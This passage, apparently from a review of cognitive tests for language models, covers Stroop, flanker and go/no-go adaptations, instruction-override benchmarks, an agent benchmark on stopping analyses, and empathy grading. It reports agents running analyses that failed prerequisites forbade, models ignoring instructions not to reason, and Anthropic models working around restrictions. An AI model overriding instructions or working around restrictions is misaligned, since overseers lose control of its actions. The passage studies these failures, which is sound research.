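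The paper appeared in September 2024 and uses the term "inhibitory control", so Momentè and colleagues could have found it by searching for that term. Perhaps they missed it, or did not count it as a dataset because it rearranges questions from four existing datasets.

Han and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 1.5 models on arithmetic, common sense, cause and effect, and science, with 3, 5, 10 or 25 examples. The largest proportional drop came from Llama3-8b on arithmetic. It got 36% of the questions right after 25 ordinary examples, but 6% after 25 examples that all had the answer A. The paper reports this drop of 30 percentage points as a decrease of 83.3%, which is the relative change.

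The full results are more mixed. Four models, four subjects and four numbers of examples make 64 comparisons. According to the published accuracies, the repeated A lowered the score in 29 of them, raised it in 29 and left it unchanged in 6. Accuracy fell in only 4 of the 16 comparisons with three examples, but in 12 of the 16 with 25 examples. A habit that strengthens with repetition would produce this increase.

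A model's preference for one answer letter can hide the effect. Qwen1.5-7b did better on arithmetic after the repeated A, by as much as 24 points. Han and colleagues suspected that the model had a bias between A and B, so they changed the letters and kept everything else the same. When the examples had the answer C and the question had the answer D, accuracy fell at every number of examples, as it did with E and F.

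Lack of knowledge is harder to separate from lack of inhibition. Llama3-70b got only 28–36% of the arithmetic questions right after ordinary examples, although guessing between two options would give about 50%. If a model can't solve a problem and the last 25 answers were all A, then A is a sensible guess. The baby has just watched the toy go to place B, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain its mistake. On the science questions, which the models nearly always answered correctly after ordinary examples, the repeated A never lowered accuracy by more than 6 points.

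Asking Llama3-8b to explain its reasoning helped a little, raising its arithmetic score after 25 examples with the answer A from 6% to 18%. With explanations and no examples, it scored 48%. Han and colleagues also gave the arithmetic questions to four mathematics students, two for each version, and found a difference of at most 2%, but four people are too few to establish much. The students also solved the example questions themselves, while the models were given the answers, so the students may have paid less attention to the pattern.

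### Flankers and colour words in text

De Langis and colleagues gave the flanker test to six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models got only 40–60% of the incongruent rows right. The researchers wrote thirty versions of their prompts to account for the effect of wording. They also checked that the models never received two letters as a single token, because that could have hidden the middle letter.

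Llama-3.1-8B got 94.4% of congruent rows right and 47.1% of incongruent ones. The high score on congruent rows does not show that it could find the middle letter, since every letter in such a row calls for the same answer. If a model used the middle letter on some trials and a flanker on the rest, it would get every congruent row right, and its score on incongruent rows would equal the fraction of trials on which it used the middle letter. For Llama-3.1-8B, that fraction would be a little less than half. If it had instead guessed on the other trials, its score on congruent rows would have been much lower. The gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence that the flankers influenced its answers, though it does not show why.

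Reasoning before answering nearly removed the problem. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason scored 91.0% on incongruent rows, and reasoning raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 63.8% to 98.5%. The models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens to solve a task that takes a person half a second, and they wrote as much for congruent rows as for incongruent ones. People slow down when they meet a conflict, whereas these models seem to have worked through every row in the same laborious way.

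*CogBattery*, by Hou and colleagues, has a broader sample of 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The models took text adaptations of 13 psychological tests, which cover memory, social reasoning and confidence as well as inhibitory control. For the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tests, the models received the same trial sequences as human participants in an earlier study. Those participants did not take the text versions, so differences between the models' results and theirs reflect both the change of test and the change of test-taker.

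| Stroop test in *CogBattery* | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on congruent trials | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| Correct on incongruent trials | 92.5 | 55.5 |
| Answered with the distracting word on incongruent trials | 4.2 | 37.6 |

The last row matters because a model can get a trial wrong in several ways, such as naming a third colour or giving an answer that the scoring program does not accept. In about 84% of their errors on incongruent trials, the models answered with the distracting word, which is the error one would expect from a failure to hold back the word. So even without ink, something in the text version leads many models to give the wrong colour.

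The effect was much weaker in larger models. Nine of the models had at least 27 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Hou and colleagues give two figures for how much more the word interfered with these models than with people, 4.3 and 8.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the lower figure runs from −3.1 to 14.2, so the true difference could be zero. At most four of the nine showed more interference than people. The large average for all 54 models comes mostly from the smaller ones.

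On the flanker task, interference averaged 12.5 points across all 54 models and 5.9 in people, but the difference was not statistically reliable. However, only 18 of the models did better than chance on the congruent rows, where the flankers agree with the answer. A model that guesses on every trial shows no interference, because it scores the same whether or not the flankers agree with the answer. Including such models in the average makes the group look more resistant to distraction than it is. Among the 18 that did better than chance, interference exceeded the human figure by 31.9 points.

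### Colour words as pictures

Models that accept images can take the Stroop test in nearly its original form. *AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, reports a study in which Suketu Patel and colleagues showed several models lists of colour words in coloured type and asked for the ink colours. When every word conflicted with its colour, GPT-4o got 91% right on lists of five words, 57% on ten and 15% on forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words, then fell to 24% at forty. In lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones dropped to almost zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which were leading models in 2025, gave similar results, so the problem was not confined to small open-weight models. Newer models may do better.

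The models' difficulty with long lists evidently didn't come from losing their place. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that they read the words almost perfectly when asked to, even when the words and colours conflicted. They may still have had trouble seeing the colours in a crowded image. Lists whose words match their colours can't rule this out, because a model can get the colour right by reading the word. Lists of plain coloured rectangles, like those in the human test, would distinguish trouble seeing the colours from a failure to hold back the word.

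In January 2025, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, without any instructions. The model recognised the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten colours right.

In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a Stroop test and two flanker tests, one with letters and one with digits, to 108 models that accept images. Accuracy was clearly lower on incongruent trials in all three tests. Some models scored near 100% on these tests, so the researchers added harder "squared" versions in which the answer options also conflict. In the squared Stroop test, for example, the target might be the word "red" in blue type. The model then has to choose the option that says "blue", even if that option is in red type and the other option says "red". GPT-4o handled the ordinary conflicts but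 still made errors on the squared ones.

Wang and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later tested 47 models and added more realistic pictures. In one, a photograph of a tennis racket is labeled "skateboard", and the model must name the object. In another, a giraffe stands in the ocean, and the model must say where giraffes naturally live. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks averaged 85.2% on congruent trials and 56.7% on incongruent ones, compared with 63.4% and 29.7% on the squared tasks.

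The larger models almost closed the gap on the ordinary versions of the classic tests. On the squared versions, small models scored at chance on both kinds of trial, while larger ones scored above chance on congruent trials and below it on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this pattern with that of people who have to answer early, after processing the picture but before resolving the conflict. They argue that a model's parameter count plays a role similar to a person's processing time.

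Scores below chance show that something pulled the larger models toward the wrong option, since guessing would have given about 50%. The comparison with processing time is less convincing. A person can take longer on a hard trial, but a model has the same number of parameters on every trial. Reasoning length would be a closer counterpart, and de Langis and colleagues found that it did not increase with conflict. A misunderstanding could also produce scores below chance. A model that interprets the task as picking the option that looks most like the target will repeatedly choose the wrong one.

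A model can show a large Stroop effect without having a goal. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image, on 23,338 pictures of colour words. CLIP matched the correct word in 99.5% of cases but the correct ink colour in only 15.9%, where guessing among the ten colours would give about 10%. The gap arises because CLIP detects words far better than ink colours. It can't be a failure to hold back a forbidden response, because CLIP doesn't follow instructions. The same imbalance in detection may explain part of the effect in models that do.

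### Counting false alarms

In *CogBattery*'s go/no-go test, the 54 models gave false alarms on an average of 25.4% of no-go trials, compared with 21.4% for people, but the difference was not reliable. The nine larger models gave no false alarms. A false-alarm rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that always answers "WITHHOLD" also gives no false alarms. Total accuracy can mislead too, since always answering "PRESS" on a test with 50 go trials and 20 no-go trials gets 71% right.

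Psychologists therefore combine the two kinds of trial in a measure called d′ (d-prime). The hit rate $H$ is the proportion of go trials with a press, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the proportion of no-go trials with a press. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. The further apart the two rates are, the larger d′ becomes.

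If either rate is exactly 0 or 1, $z$ is infinite. To avoid this, Hou and colleagues add 0.5 to each number of presses and 1 to each number of trials. Suppose a model presses on 45 of 50 go trials and on 5 of 20 no-go trials. Then

$$H = \frac{45.5}{51} \approx 0.892, \qquad F = \frac{5.5}{21} \approx 0.262$$

$$d' \approx 1.24 - (-0.64) = 1.88$$

A more cautious model might press on 40 of the go trials and 3 of the no-go trials. It makes fewer false alarms but misses more go signals. Its d′ is about 1.79. The two models distinguish go from no-go signals about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they press.

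A model that always presses should score zero because its answers do not depend on the signal. With the correction, its press rates are 50.5/51 (0.990) on go trials and 20.5/21 (0.976) on no-go trials, which gives a d′ of about 0.35. The score is above zero because adding half a press changes a rate based on 20 trials more than one based on 50. A model that always withholds gets about −0.35 for the same reason. With equal numbers of go and no-go trials, both would score exactly zero. On a test this short, a d′ of 0.3 is no evidence that a model can tell the signals apart.

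### Failures that may not be failures of inhibition

A model can fail any of these tests because it misunderstands the instructions. In de Langis and colleagues' flanker test, one reasoning model's output raised the possibility that the middle letter might be not "the exact center, but the third in the sequence". The third letter is the centre of a five-letter row but a flanker in a seven-letter row. A model that always took the third letter as its target would do well on congruent rows and badly on incongruent rows of seven, which is the same pattern that distraction by the flankers would produce, even though the model was answering from the letter it had taken as its target.

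Hou and colleagues tried to exclude models that could not do a task by requiring above-chance accuracy on congruent trials. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove comprehension, because a model can pass by reading the flankers or the distracting word. A better check would include trials with no distractors, such as a single letter in the flanker test or a coloured rectangle in the Stroop test. If a model answers these correctly but fails on incongruent trials, distraction is a more likely cause. Asking for the third letter of seven would also show whether the model can locate a position at all.

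The choice of models also limits the findings. Han and colleagues, de Langis and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues all tested open-weight models, many of them small, and most answered without reasoning first. Larger models showed less interference in *CogBattery*, as did models that reasoned first in the flanker test. These studies therefore do not show that language models in general lack inhibitory control. Only Patel and colleagues' long lists caused large failures in several leading models of the time.

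### One ability or several

Even a perfect set of tests might not yield a single score for inhibitory control, because people's scores on different inhibition tests correlate poorly. Naomi Friedman and Akira Miyake reported in 2004 that holding back a habitual response and resisting distraction were closely related, but that neither was related to resisting interference from earlier memories. In *Should We Stop Thinking About Inhibition?* (2018), Alodie Rey-Mermet and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between inhibition tests in younger and older adults, and questioned whether a general ability to inhibit exists.

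The tests may be part of the explanation. Luo and colleagues point to *The Reliability Paradox* (2018), in which Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner argue that the most dependable laboratory effects are often poor at distinguishing people. Nearly everyone is slower on incongruent Stroop trials, and by similar amounts, so the effect is easy to reproduce. But because people differ so little, chance can easily change how they rank when they retake the test.

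Unreliable scores also make correlations look weaker than they are. A standard formula in psychological testing relates the correlation that researchers observe to the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, where 1 means no measurement error. If the true correlation is 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.3. Weak correlations between inhibition tests are therefore compatible with a shared ability that the tests measure unreliably. But the formula can't show that this ability exists, and finding it would require better tests.

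Language models differ from one another far more than people do, which makes them easier to rank. Hou and colleagues report reliabilities of at least 0.869 for every test in *CogBattery* except one in which models bet on their own answers. If two inhibition tests disagree about models, measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain it. Agreement would be hard to interpret, because differences in model size alone could produce it.

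The kinds of error models made are some evidence that the tests measure inhibitory control. In the text Stroop test, most wrong answers were the distracting word, and in the squared tests larger models scored well below chance. A general weakness at difficult tasks would have produced more varied errors. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the models use a general control mechanism across the tests, because some models were consistently better than others, but differences in size or training quality could produce the same result.

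Studies that separate inhibitory control from other abilities also support the construct. De Langis and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Miyake and others, which found that working memory, inhibition and flexibility are correlated but distinct in people. The models De Langis and colleagues tested exceeded typical human scores on most memory tests but did worse than people on the flanker test. Kean and Boix-Adsera removed a small part of the internal activity that supported logical inference in two models. Accuracy on logic problems fell from almost 100% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, while performance on a group of control tasks that included the text Stroop test did not change. Whatever the Stroop test measures in these models therefore does not depend on the activity that was removed.

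This evidence justifies testing inhibition separately from memory and reasoning, but not averaging the inhibition tests. The nine larger models in *CogBattery* made no false alarms on go/no-go. On the flanker test, the same models averaged 10 points more interference than people, an excess that came from four of the nine. Averaging the two results would hide both the lack of false alarms on go/no-go and some models' weakness on the flanker test.

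## Inhibitory control in instructions and agent tasks

The text Stroop test relies on a reading habit that people have and models may lack. Training gives models other habits, such as completing a famous quotation, formatting advice as a list, or finishing a task they have started. Several benchmarks require a model to suppress one of these habits, though they are not labeled as tests of inhibitory control.

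### Famous quotations with a different ending

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes its eleven winning entries. One of them, the memo trap, asks a model to write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. An item might ask for a sentence that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". A program scores the item by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and "fonder". The set has 936 items, and human workers agreed with the answer key on every item they checked.

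Another winning entry asks the model to copy sentences exactly, mistakes included. One sentence is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the model must reproduce "prios". Small models usually did, while larger ones more often corrected the spelling. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models have learned more firmly which text is likely, and so rely less on the instruction in the prompt. The direction of the trend supports this, because small models should have done worst if the tasks were just hard.

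*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks recovered in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on all eleven either fell and then recovered or stayed flat as model size increased. One example is unlikely to give a model a new ability, so part of the original failure probably came from how the models interpreted the request.

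Recent models still memorise the kind of text that memo traps rely on. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of existing riddles and asked them to continue each one word for word. Average similarity to the original, where 1 is an exact match, ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6.

*Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) turns the idea into a multiple-choice test called ProverbIT. One item gives the start of an Italian proverb, "A buon intenditor" ("To a wise man"), which ends "poche parole" (few words). The options include "foche canore" (singing seals), which sounds like the true ending, and "molte parole" (many words), which reverses it. No item offers the true ending, so the correct choice is always "None of the other answers". A model that always picked that option would score 100% without reading the proverbs. Adding items that include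 the true ending would expose this strategy.

### Instructions that contradict training

Companies teach models to follow instructions partly by training them on example answers. These answers share conventions, such as putting comments in code, giving advice in lists, and being correct. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) listed such conventions in *Inverse IFEval* and wrote 1,012 items that go against them, half in English and half in Chinese.

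The items are of eight types. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must answer ten easy questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, but get only five right. In a third, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must say how many they assemble in 20 days. The options are 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519, but the total is 1520, so a good reply points out that every option is wrong.

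Models grade the answers, and on a validation set, 98% of their grades matched scores that human experts had verified. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English items, at 76%, and a small Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning first scored lowest, at 30%. A larger Qwen3 model that also answers without reasoning first ranked fifth on IFEval, an earlier benchmark of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on this one.

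Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia", which sounds much like weak inhibitory control. But the eight types do not behave like eight measures of one ability, as two of them show:

| Model (English items) | Deliberately wrong answers (%) | Flawed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 90 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | 66 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 58 | 6 |
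| Qwen3-235B, not reasoning | 22 | 35 |

If both types mainly required a model to hold back a habit, reasoning should have helped Qwen3-235B on both or on neither. The flawed questions probably test something else. The television item contains no instruction to hold back, so the model has to recognize that the question is faulty and infer that saying so is welcome.

Some items also combine several demands. One database item forbids comments, requires variable names made of one letter and a number, and allows no text outside the code. A model could obey the ban on comments and still fail the item by breaking another rule.

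### Models told not to reason

Many current models reason at length before they answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether six of these models could suppress this reasoning. They turned off each model's reasoning mode, or set it to the lowest level if it could not be turned off. In a stricter condition, they also told the models to give the final answer directly, without reasoning.

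One question asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of $5\sqrt{5}$. The model had to answer it in three formats, by saying whether 50 was correct, choosing among four options, or supplying the number itself. Under the stricter instruction, Qwen3-32B answered only "yes" in the first format and only "C" in the second, but it wrote out the whole derivation in the third.

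The table shows how often the models' visible text contained a step of reasoning across six benchmarks, two for each format.

| Question format | Reasoning mode off or minimal (%) | Also told not to reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open answer | 99.7 | 62.0 |

GPT-5.5 labelled what counted as reasoning. Five people also labelled a sample of 600 outputs, and their labels matched GPT-5.5's 98.8% of the time on average, so the rates are probably reliable.

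It is less clear that the 62% reflects a failure of inhibition. The stricter instruction lowered the models' accuracy by about 15 percentage points on open questions but hardly at all on yes-or-no questions. In another condition, the researchers began the reply with "The answer is" and let four of the models continue. Accuracy on open questions fell from 84% to 33%, so the models evidently needed the written steps to get these questions right. Reading the word aloud doesn't help a person in a Stroop test, but reasoning against instructions often helps a model answer correctly. The model's goals of following the instruction and answering correctly conflict, and it breaks the instruction to get the answer right.

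The measure also covers only visible text. A model that writes just "50" may have done the same work internally, so compliance here means only that it held back from writing the work out. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the computation itself stopped.

### Analyses that should end early

*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tests whether an agent will abandon a task when its own results show it should. The name comes from the five stages of a method for improving industrial processes: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. The method has explicit prerequisites. For instance, an engineer must show that a gauge is reliable before analysing its measurements. The benchmark has 97 tasks drawn from 15 industrial cases. In each task, the agent requests data in batches, runs statistical analyses and writes a report for a manager.

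In one case, a factory may reject at most 2% of its circuit boards. Inspectors judge the boards by eye, and in a first study their verdicts often differ from an agreed answer key. The factory rewrites its inspection criteria and runs a second study. The benchmark scores each inspector's agreement with the key on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and requires at least 0.60 from every inspector.

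In one version of the data, the lowest score in the second study is 0.94, so the agent should go on to analyse the factory's reject rate. In another version, the lowest score is 0.55, which means the reject counts are based on unreliable verdicts, so the agent should report the problem and stop. The brief and the sequence of steps up to that decision are the same in both versions.

When given the second version, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the new criteria "did not establish a reliable measurement system", but still ran four more analyses on the production data. All 13 models in the study continued past this point.

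Forty decision points in the benchmark have both a "proceed" version, in which the agent should continue, and a "stop" version, in which it should either end the project or switch to a different analysis. The models chose correctly in 92% of the proceed cases and 19% of the stop cases. Misreading the data explains only some of the errors in the stop cases. In 272 stop cases, the agent had correctly reported the values that ruled out the next analysis, but it still chose wrongly in 201 of these.

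In 174 of the 201 cases, the agent's record lists the failed check before the forbidden analysis. This resembles the reaching errors of Diamond's infants. But a single script can run both, so this order does not prove that the model had seen the failed result before it started the analysis.

The automatic scoring is also strict, counting a forbidden analysis as an error even if the report warns the reader not to rely on it, as Astra's report did. Certified quality experts therefore reviewed 60 decisions from 11 of the models and judged what the reports concluded. They considered 50% of the stop decisions and 75% of the proceed decisions correct, compared with 17% and 90% under automatic scoring of the same sample. Expert review thus reduces the gap between stop and proceed decisions from 73 points to 25, so much of the gap comes from analyses that the agents ran but did not misuse.

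The brief itself gives the agent a reason to continue. In the circuit-board case, the manager asks whether the reject share has held steady and how it compares with the 2% limit. The agent can't answer either question without the analyses that a failed inspection study rules out, so an agent that carries on may simply be doing what the manager asked.

### The effect of permission to stop

The researchers added a paragraph to the brief to find out how much of the failure came from pressure to finish. The new paragraph begins by saying that "stopping is a complete answer", then that a project that ends at a failed prerequisite will count as complete and that continuing past one will earn nothing. It does not name any prerequisite or threshold.

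With this paragraph, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on stop cases rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on proceed cases fell from 82% to 67%. A model that had merely become readier to stop would also improve on one and decline on the other. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two figures, helps to separate these possibilities:

$$\text{before: } \frac{23 + 82}{2} = 52.5\% \qquad \text{after: } \frac{79 + 67}{2} = 73\%$$

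If each decision were scored separately, an agent would score 50% by always proceeding, always stopping or tossing a coin. If the paragraph had only made Astra stop at random at some of the points where it used to proceed, Astra would have had to stop at 73% of them to get from 23% to 79% on stop cases. Its accuracy on proceed cases would then have dropped from 82% to about 22%. It actually dropped to 67%, which means that Astra mostly stopped where its results warranted it. The d′ measure from go/no-go testing also rises, from about 0.2 to 1.2, if every error on a proceed case is counted as a stop.

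The two percentages do not cover perfectly matched cases, because some proceed decisions have no stop version. Astra initially scored 94% on the proceed decisions that have one, which makes its initial balanced accuracy 58.5%. Even if its entire net loss on proceed cases fell among these, its final balanced accuracy would be about 73%, so it would still have improved.

None of the other models changed as much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 17% to 44% on stop cases while staying at 81% on proceed cases. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% on stop cases. The other ten gained between 2 and 21 points, and every model except Astra remained below 50% on stop cases.

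The researchers then repeated the experiment with Astra and DeepSeek-v4-pro, the models that had changed most and least. They chose 16 stop tasks and a proceed version of each, and gave all 32 to both models three times under each of five instructions, for 960 runs.

| Instruction | Astra: stop / proceed (%) | DeepSeek: stop / proceed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original brief | 21 / 81 | 19 / 78 |
| Permission to stop | 70 / 70 | 19 / 79 |
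| Permission in other words | 70 / 73 | 28 / 82 |
| Rule about prerequisites, no permission | 33 / 40 | 44 / 77 |
| Same rule, with automatic checks | 47 / 50 | 49 / 81 |

Astra's gain held up and did not depend on the exact wording. The number of decision points where it got both the stop and proceed versions right rose from an average of 2.3 to 10 out of 16. A general tendency to stop could not have produced this rise, because it would have made Astra fail the proceed versions. Stop accuracy was somewhat lower than the original 79%, as expected when researchers select a model for its unusually large change.

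The rule barred agents from running an analysis whose prerequisite had failed, and listed the main prerequisites. Unlike permission, it helped DeepSeek, and it had almost no drawback. Astra did worse with the rule than with permission on both kinds of case. The benchmark counts decisions an agent never reaches because it stopped too early as errors, which is how Astra's balanced accuracy could fall to 36.5%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

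### Inhibition or instruction-following

A test of inhibitory control needs a pull toward the wrong response and a way to show that the pull causes the failures. The pull need not be a habit, since Diamond's definition, quoted in Le Moyne College's neuropsychology course handout *Executive Functions & Tests* (2025), also includes an "external lure".

The memo trap comes closest to meeting both conditions. The famous ending is the habitual response the model has to suppress, and the score directly compares it with the requested ending. But the task lacks a control for the possibility that a model might be bad at ending any sentence with a given word. Making the same request with unfamiliar sentences would provide that control, because a model that succeeds on those and fails on famous quotations must be failing because of the familiar ending.

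*Inverse IFEval* is weaker on both counts because it assumes, without checking, that every model follows each convention by habit, and it has no ordinary version of each item for comparison. A low score shows that a model follows instructions poorly, and weak inhibition is one possible cause. Laboratory tests of inhibition also require people to follow instructions, but the congruent trials show whether they can. *DMAIC-Bench* has such a comparison in its proceed cases. However, the pull to proceed is mostly external, coming from the data provided and the manager's questions, and the agent needs statistical knowledge as well as restraint.

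*A Cognitive Battery for Foundation Models*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, draws on psychology for its test of executive control, *Dynamic Rule Override*. The battery consists of five computer-generated tests with 25,390 items in total, and it also covers attention, learning, metacognition and theory of mind. An item based on overriding a rule might have a model sort numbers from smallest to largest, then tell it to reverse the order whenever the list contains a seven. The model would have to drop the practised rule when a seven appears and follow it otherwise.

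Each test varies its difficulty in steps, for example by adding rules, and records how accuracy declines. This could help tell abilities apart. A model that gets worse as the number of rules grows may be running out of working memory. If it gets worse only when a new rule contradicts a well-practised one, weak inhibition or poor flexibility is more likely. The paper describes the design and leaves model scores to a later release, so there are no results yet from Dynamic Rule Override on how well models suppress a rule.

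In 2025, Momentè and colleagues had no dataset for inhibitory control. The memo trap could have filled that gap, because it met their standard of a dataset that a program can score. It had been public for two years, but it appeared in a collection about model size.

### Unable to stop, or not inclined to

A model that continues when it should stop may be unable to stop, or it may be able to stop but rarely do so. A better instruction can correct a tendency, but fixing an inability takes more training or a different model. Burnell and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude propensities from their list of abilities.

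For Astra, the permission result shows fairly clearly that it already had the statistical knowledge and could act on it. The added paragraph did not say which projects to end, so Astra had to work that out from its own analyses, and in most stop cases it did. The original 23% therefore measured what Astra tends to do when a brief asks for a full analysis, and greatly understated what it can do.

A high score on matched cases is evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score under one instruction is only weak evidence that the ability is missing. A researcher who had tried only permission with DeepSeek-v4-pro would have found no effect and might have concluded that the model could not stop. Yet a stated rule more than doubled its accuracy on stop cases. The model may be unable to get the remaining cases right, or it may need an instruction that nobody has tried.

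However, giving the agent permission to stop weakens the test of inhibition by removing part of the temptation to continue. Under the original brief, an agent that stops leaves a manager's questions unanswered, but that matters much less once stopping earns full credit. Astra's 79% shows that it can recognise a failed prerequisite and act on it when it has little reason to continue. How well it resists strong temptation remains uncertain, because under the original brief the manager had partly asked it to continue. A better test would state at the outset that invalid analyses are unacceptable and then vary the temptation, for instance by having the manager press for a result.

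Missing knowledge can also look like a failure to stop. In a small extension of *DMAIC-Bench* to genetics, three OpenAI models got 20 of 24 stop decisions right on their first attempts when the brief stated what each failed check ruled out, but 17 when it gave only the numerical thresholds. The decline came from studies in which the patients and the healthy participants had entirely separate ancestry, which makes a genetic comparison between them meaningless. In those studies, correct decisions fell from four out of six to none. The models may not have worked out that the comparison was invalid, in which case they saw no reason to stop.

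Reports from real use can't settle these questions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, during evaluations and internal use. Such an incident shows that the behaviour occurs, but there is no count of the times a model met a similar restriction and stopped. There is also no matched case to show whether the model understood the restriction, or whether a clearer instruction would have made it stop. A full run of *DMAIC-Bench* provides such counts, with 52 decisions where the agent should stop or change course and 248 where it should proceed.

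## Empathy and the need for human graders

Designers of empathy tests often can't write down the right response in advance, as they can for an inhibitory control test, where it might be an ink colour or a decision to stop. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a woman prepares a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao asked whether smiling through the dinner had felt as if something were stuck in her chest. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

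Lv and colleagues prefer Doubao's reply, and many readers would agree. But another woman in the same position might find it intrusive and want advice on what to say to her husband. A fixed answer key can't suit both women. A reply should also make the person feel understood, and the text alone doesn't show whether it did. Researchers have therefore usually asked people to grade empathic replies.

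### Recognising a feeling, expressing understanding, feeling understood

If somebody has already labelled a feeling, a program can grade how well a model recognises it. *Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that models match or exceed people at working out from text what somebody feels.

But the labels can be doubtful. In one item that Lv and colleagues discuss, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying how to improve it. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The answer key labels the colleague's emotion as aversion or dissatisfaction, while most models answered "grievance", which a reader could also defend. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that people often label emotions differently, so a model can give a plausible answer and still be marked wrong.

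Expressing understanding is a separate skill from having it. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) found that people feel empathy but systematically fail to express it. Of the nine models Lv and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy on questions with an answer key, in both Chinese and English. But when the researchers compared the models' replies in conversation, GPT-5's ranked ninth in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 was less accurate on the questions, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English.

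The most direct way to find out whether a reply made someone feel understood is to ask that person. Anyone else who grades the reply is judging how empathic it sounds. Momentè and colleagues' definition of empathy also includes sharing the other person's feeling, and grading a reply cannot show whether the model does that.

### How EmotionQueen graded its answers

*EmotionQueen* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an empathy dataset. GPT-4 graded the answers and people checked only a sample, but Momentè and colleagues set the dataset aside on the grounds that it required human evaluation.

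GPT-4 also wrote the dataset's 10,000 statements, which concern achievements, family and friends, health, money and accidents. Some mention an important event and a routine one, as in "I ran into an old middle school classmate on my way to buy medicine". A good reply asks about the medicine. Other statements contain two equally important events, an emotion the speaker doesn't name, or an unspoken need for practical help.

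Each reply gets two marks of 0 or 1, PASS for recognising the event, emotion or need, and WIN for responding to it with empathy. Suppose a user has visited their sick mother in hospital and then gone to the supermarket. "Is your mother okay?" earns the WIN point, while "Everyone's mother gets sick eventually" does not. On unnamed emotions, GPT-3.5 had a PASS rate of 100% but a WIN rate of 21.5%.

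As a human check, three graduate students in psychology graded a sample by the same criteria. Their scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.991, but the researchers had replaced any statement on which the students' agreement was below 0.7, so the most debatable cases didn't count. The correlation also appears to compare the scores of whole models, not the grades of single replies. The eleven models ranged from 28.7 to 93.4 points overall. With differences that large, two graders could disagree about many replies and still give each model similar scores.

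Any laboratory can run EmotionQueen with a model as grader, so it counts as an automated test on all but the narrower definition. "Requires human evaluation" is therefore not a fair description of it. Momentè and colleagues may have meant that nobody should trust GPT-4's grades without human graders. That would be reasonable in early 2025, but it is an objection to the test's validity and doesn't mean that running it requires people.

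A better reason to doubt the benchmark's validity is that the task, rather than anything about the speaker, determines which reply counts as good. Chen and colleagues use the statement "I've been busy with work all day" to illustrate two tasks. In the task about unnamed emotions, a good reply asks whether the user feels overwhelmed and has tried to relax. In the task about practical needs, a good reply offers to order takeout. Nobody can ask the speaker which reply would have helped, because GPT-4 invented the statement.

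### How people grade empathy

Human graders start with a rubric, such as EPITOME, a set of criteria for mental health forums. One of its criteria is whether a response tries to explore the other person's experiences and feelings, and raters choose between no attempt, a weak attempt and a strong attempt. Experts consider "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" a weak attempt because it sends the person elsewhere for support.

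Next, researchers recruit raters and decide how many will judge each response. For EPITOME, eight freelance workers trained for up to an hour, and one of them judged each response. With only one rating per response, nobody can tell whether a second rater would have agreed.

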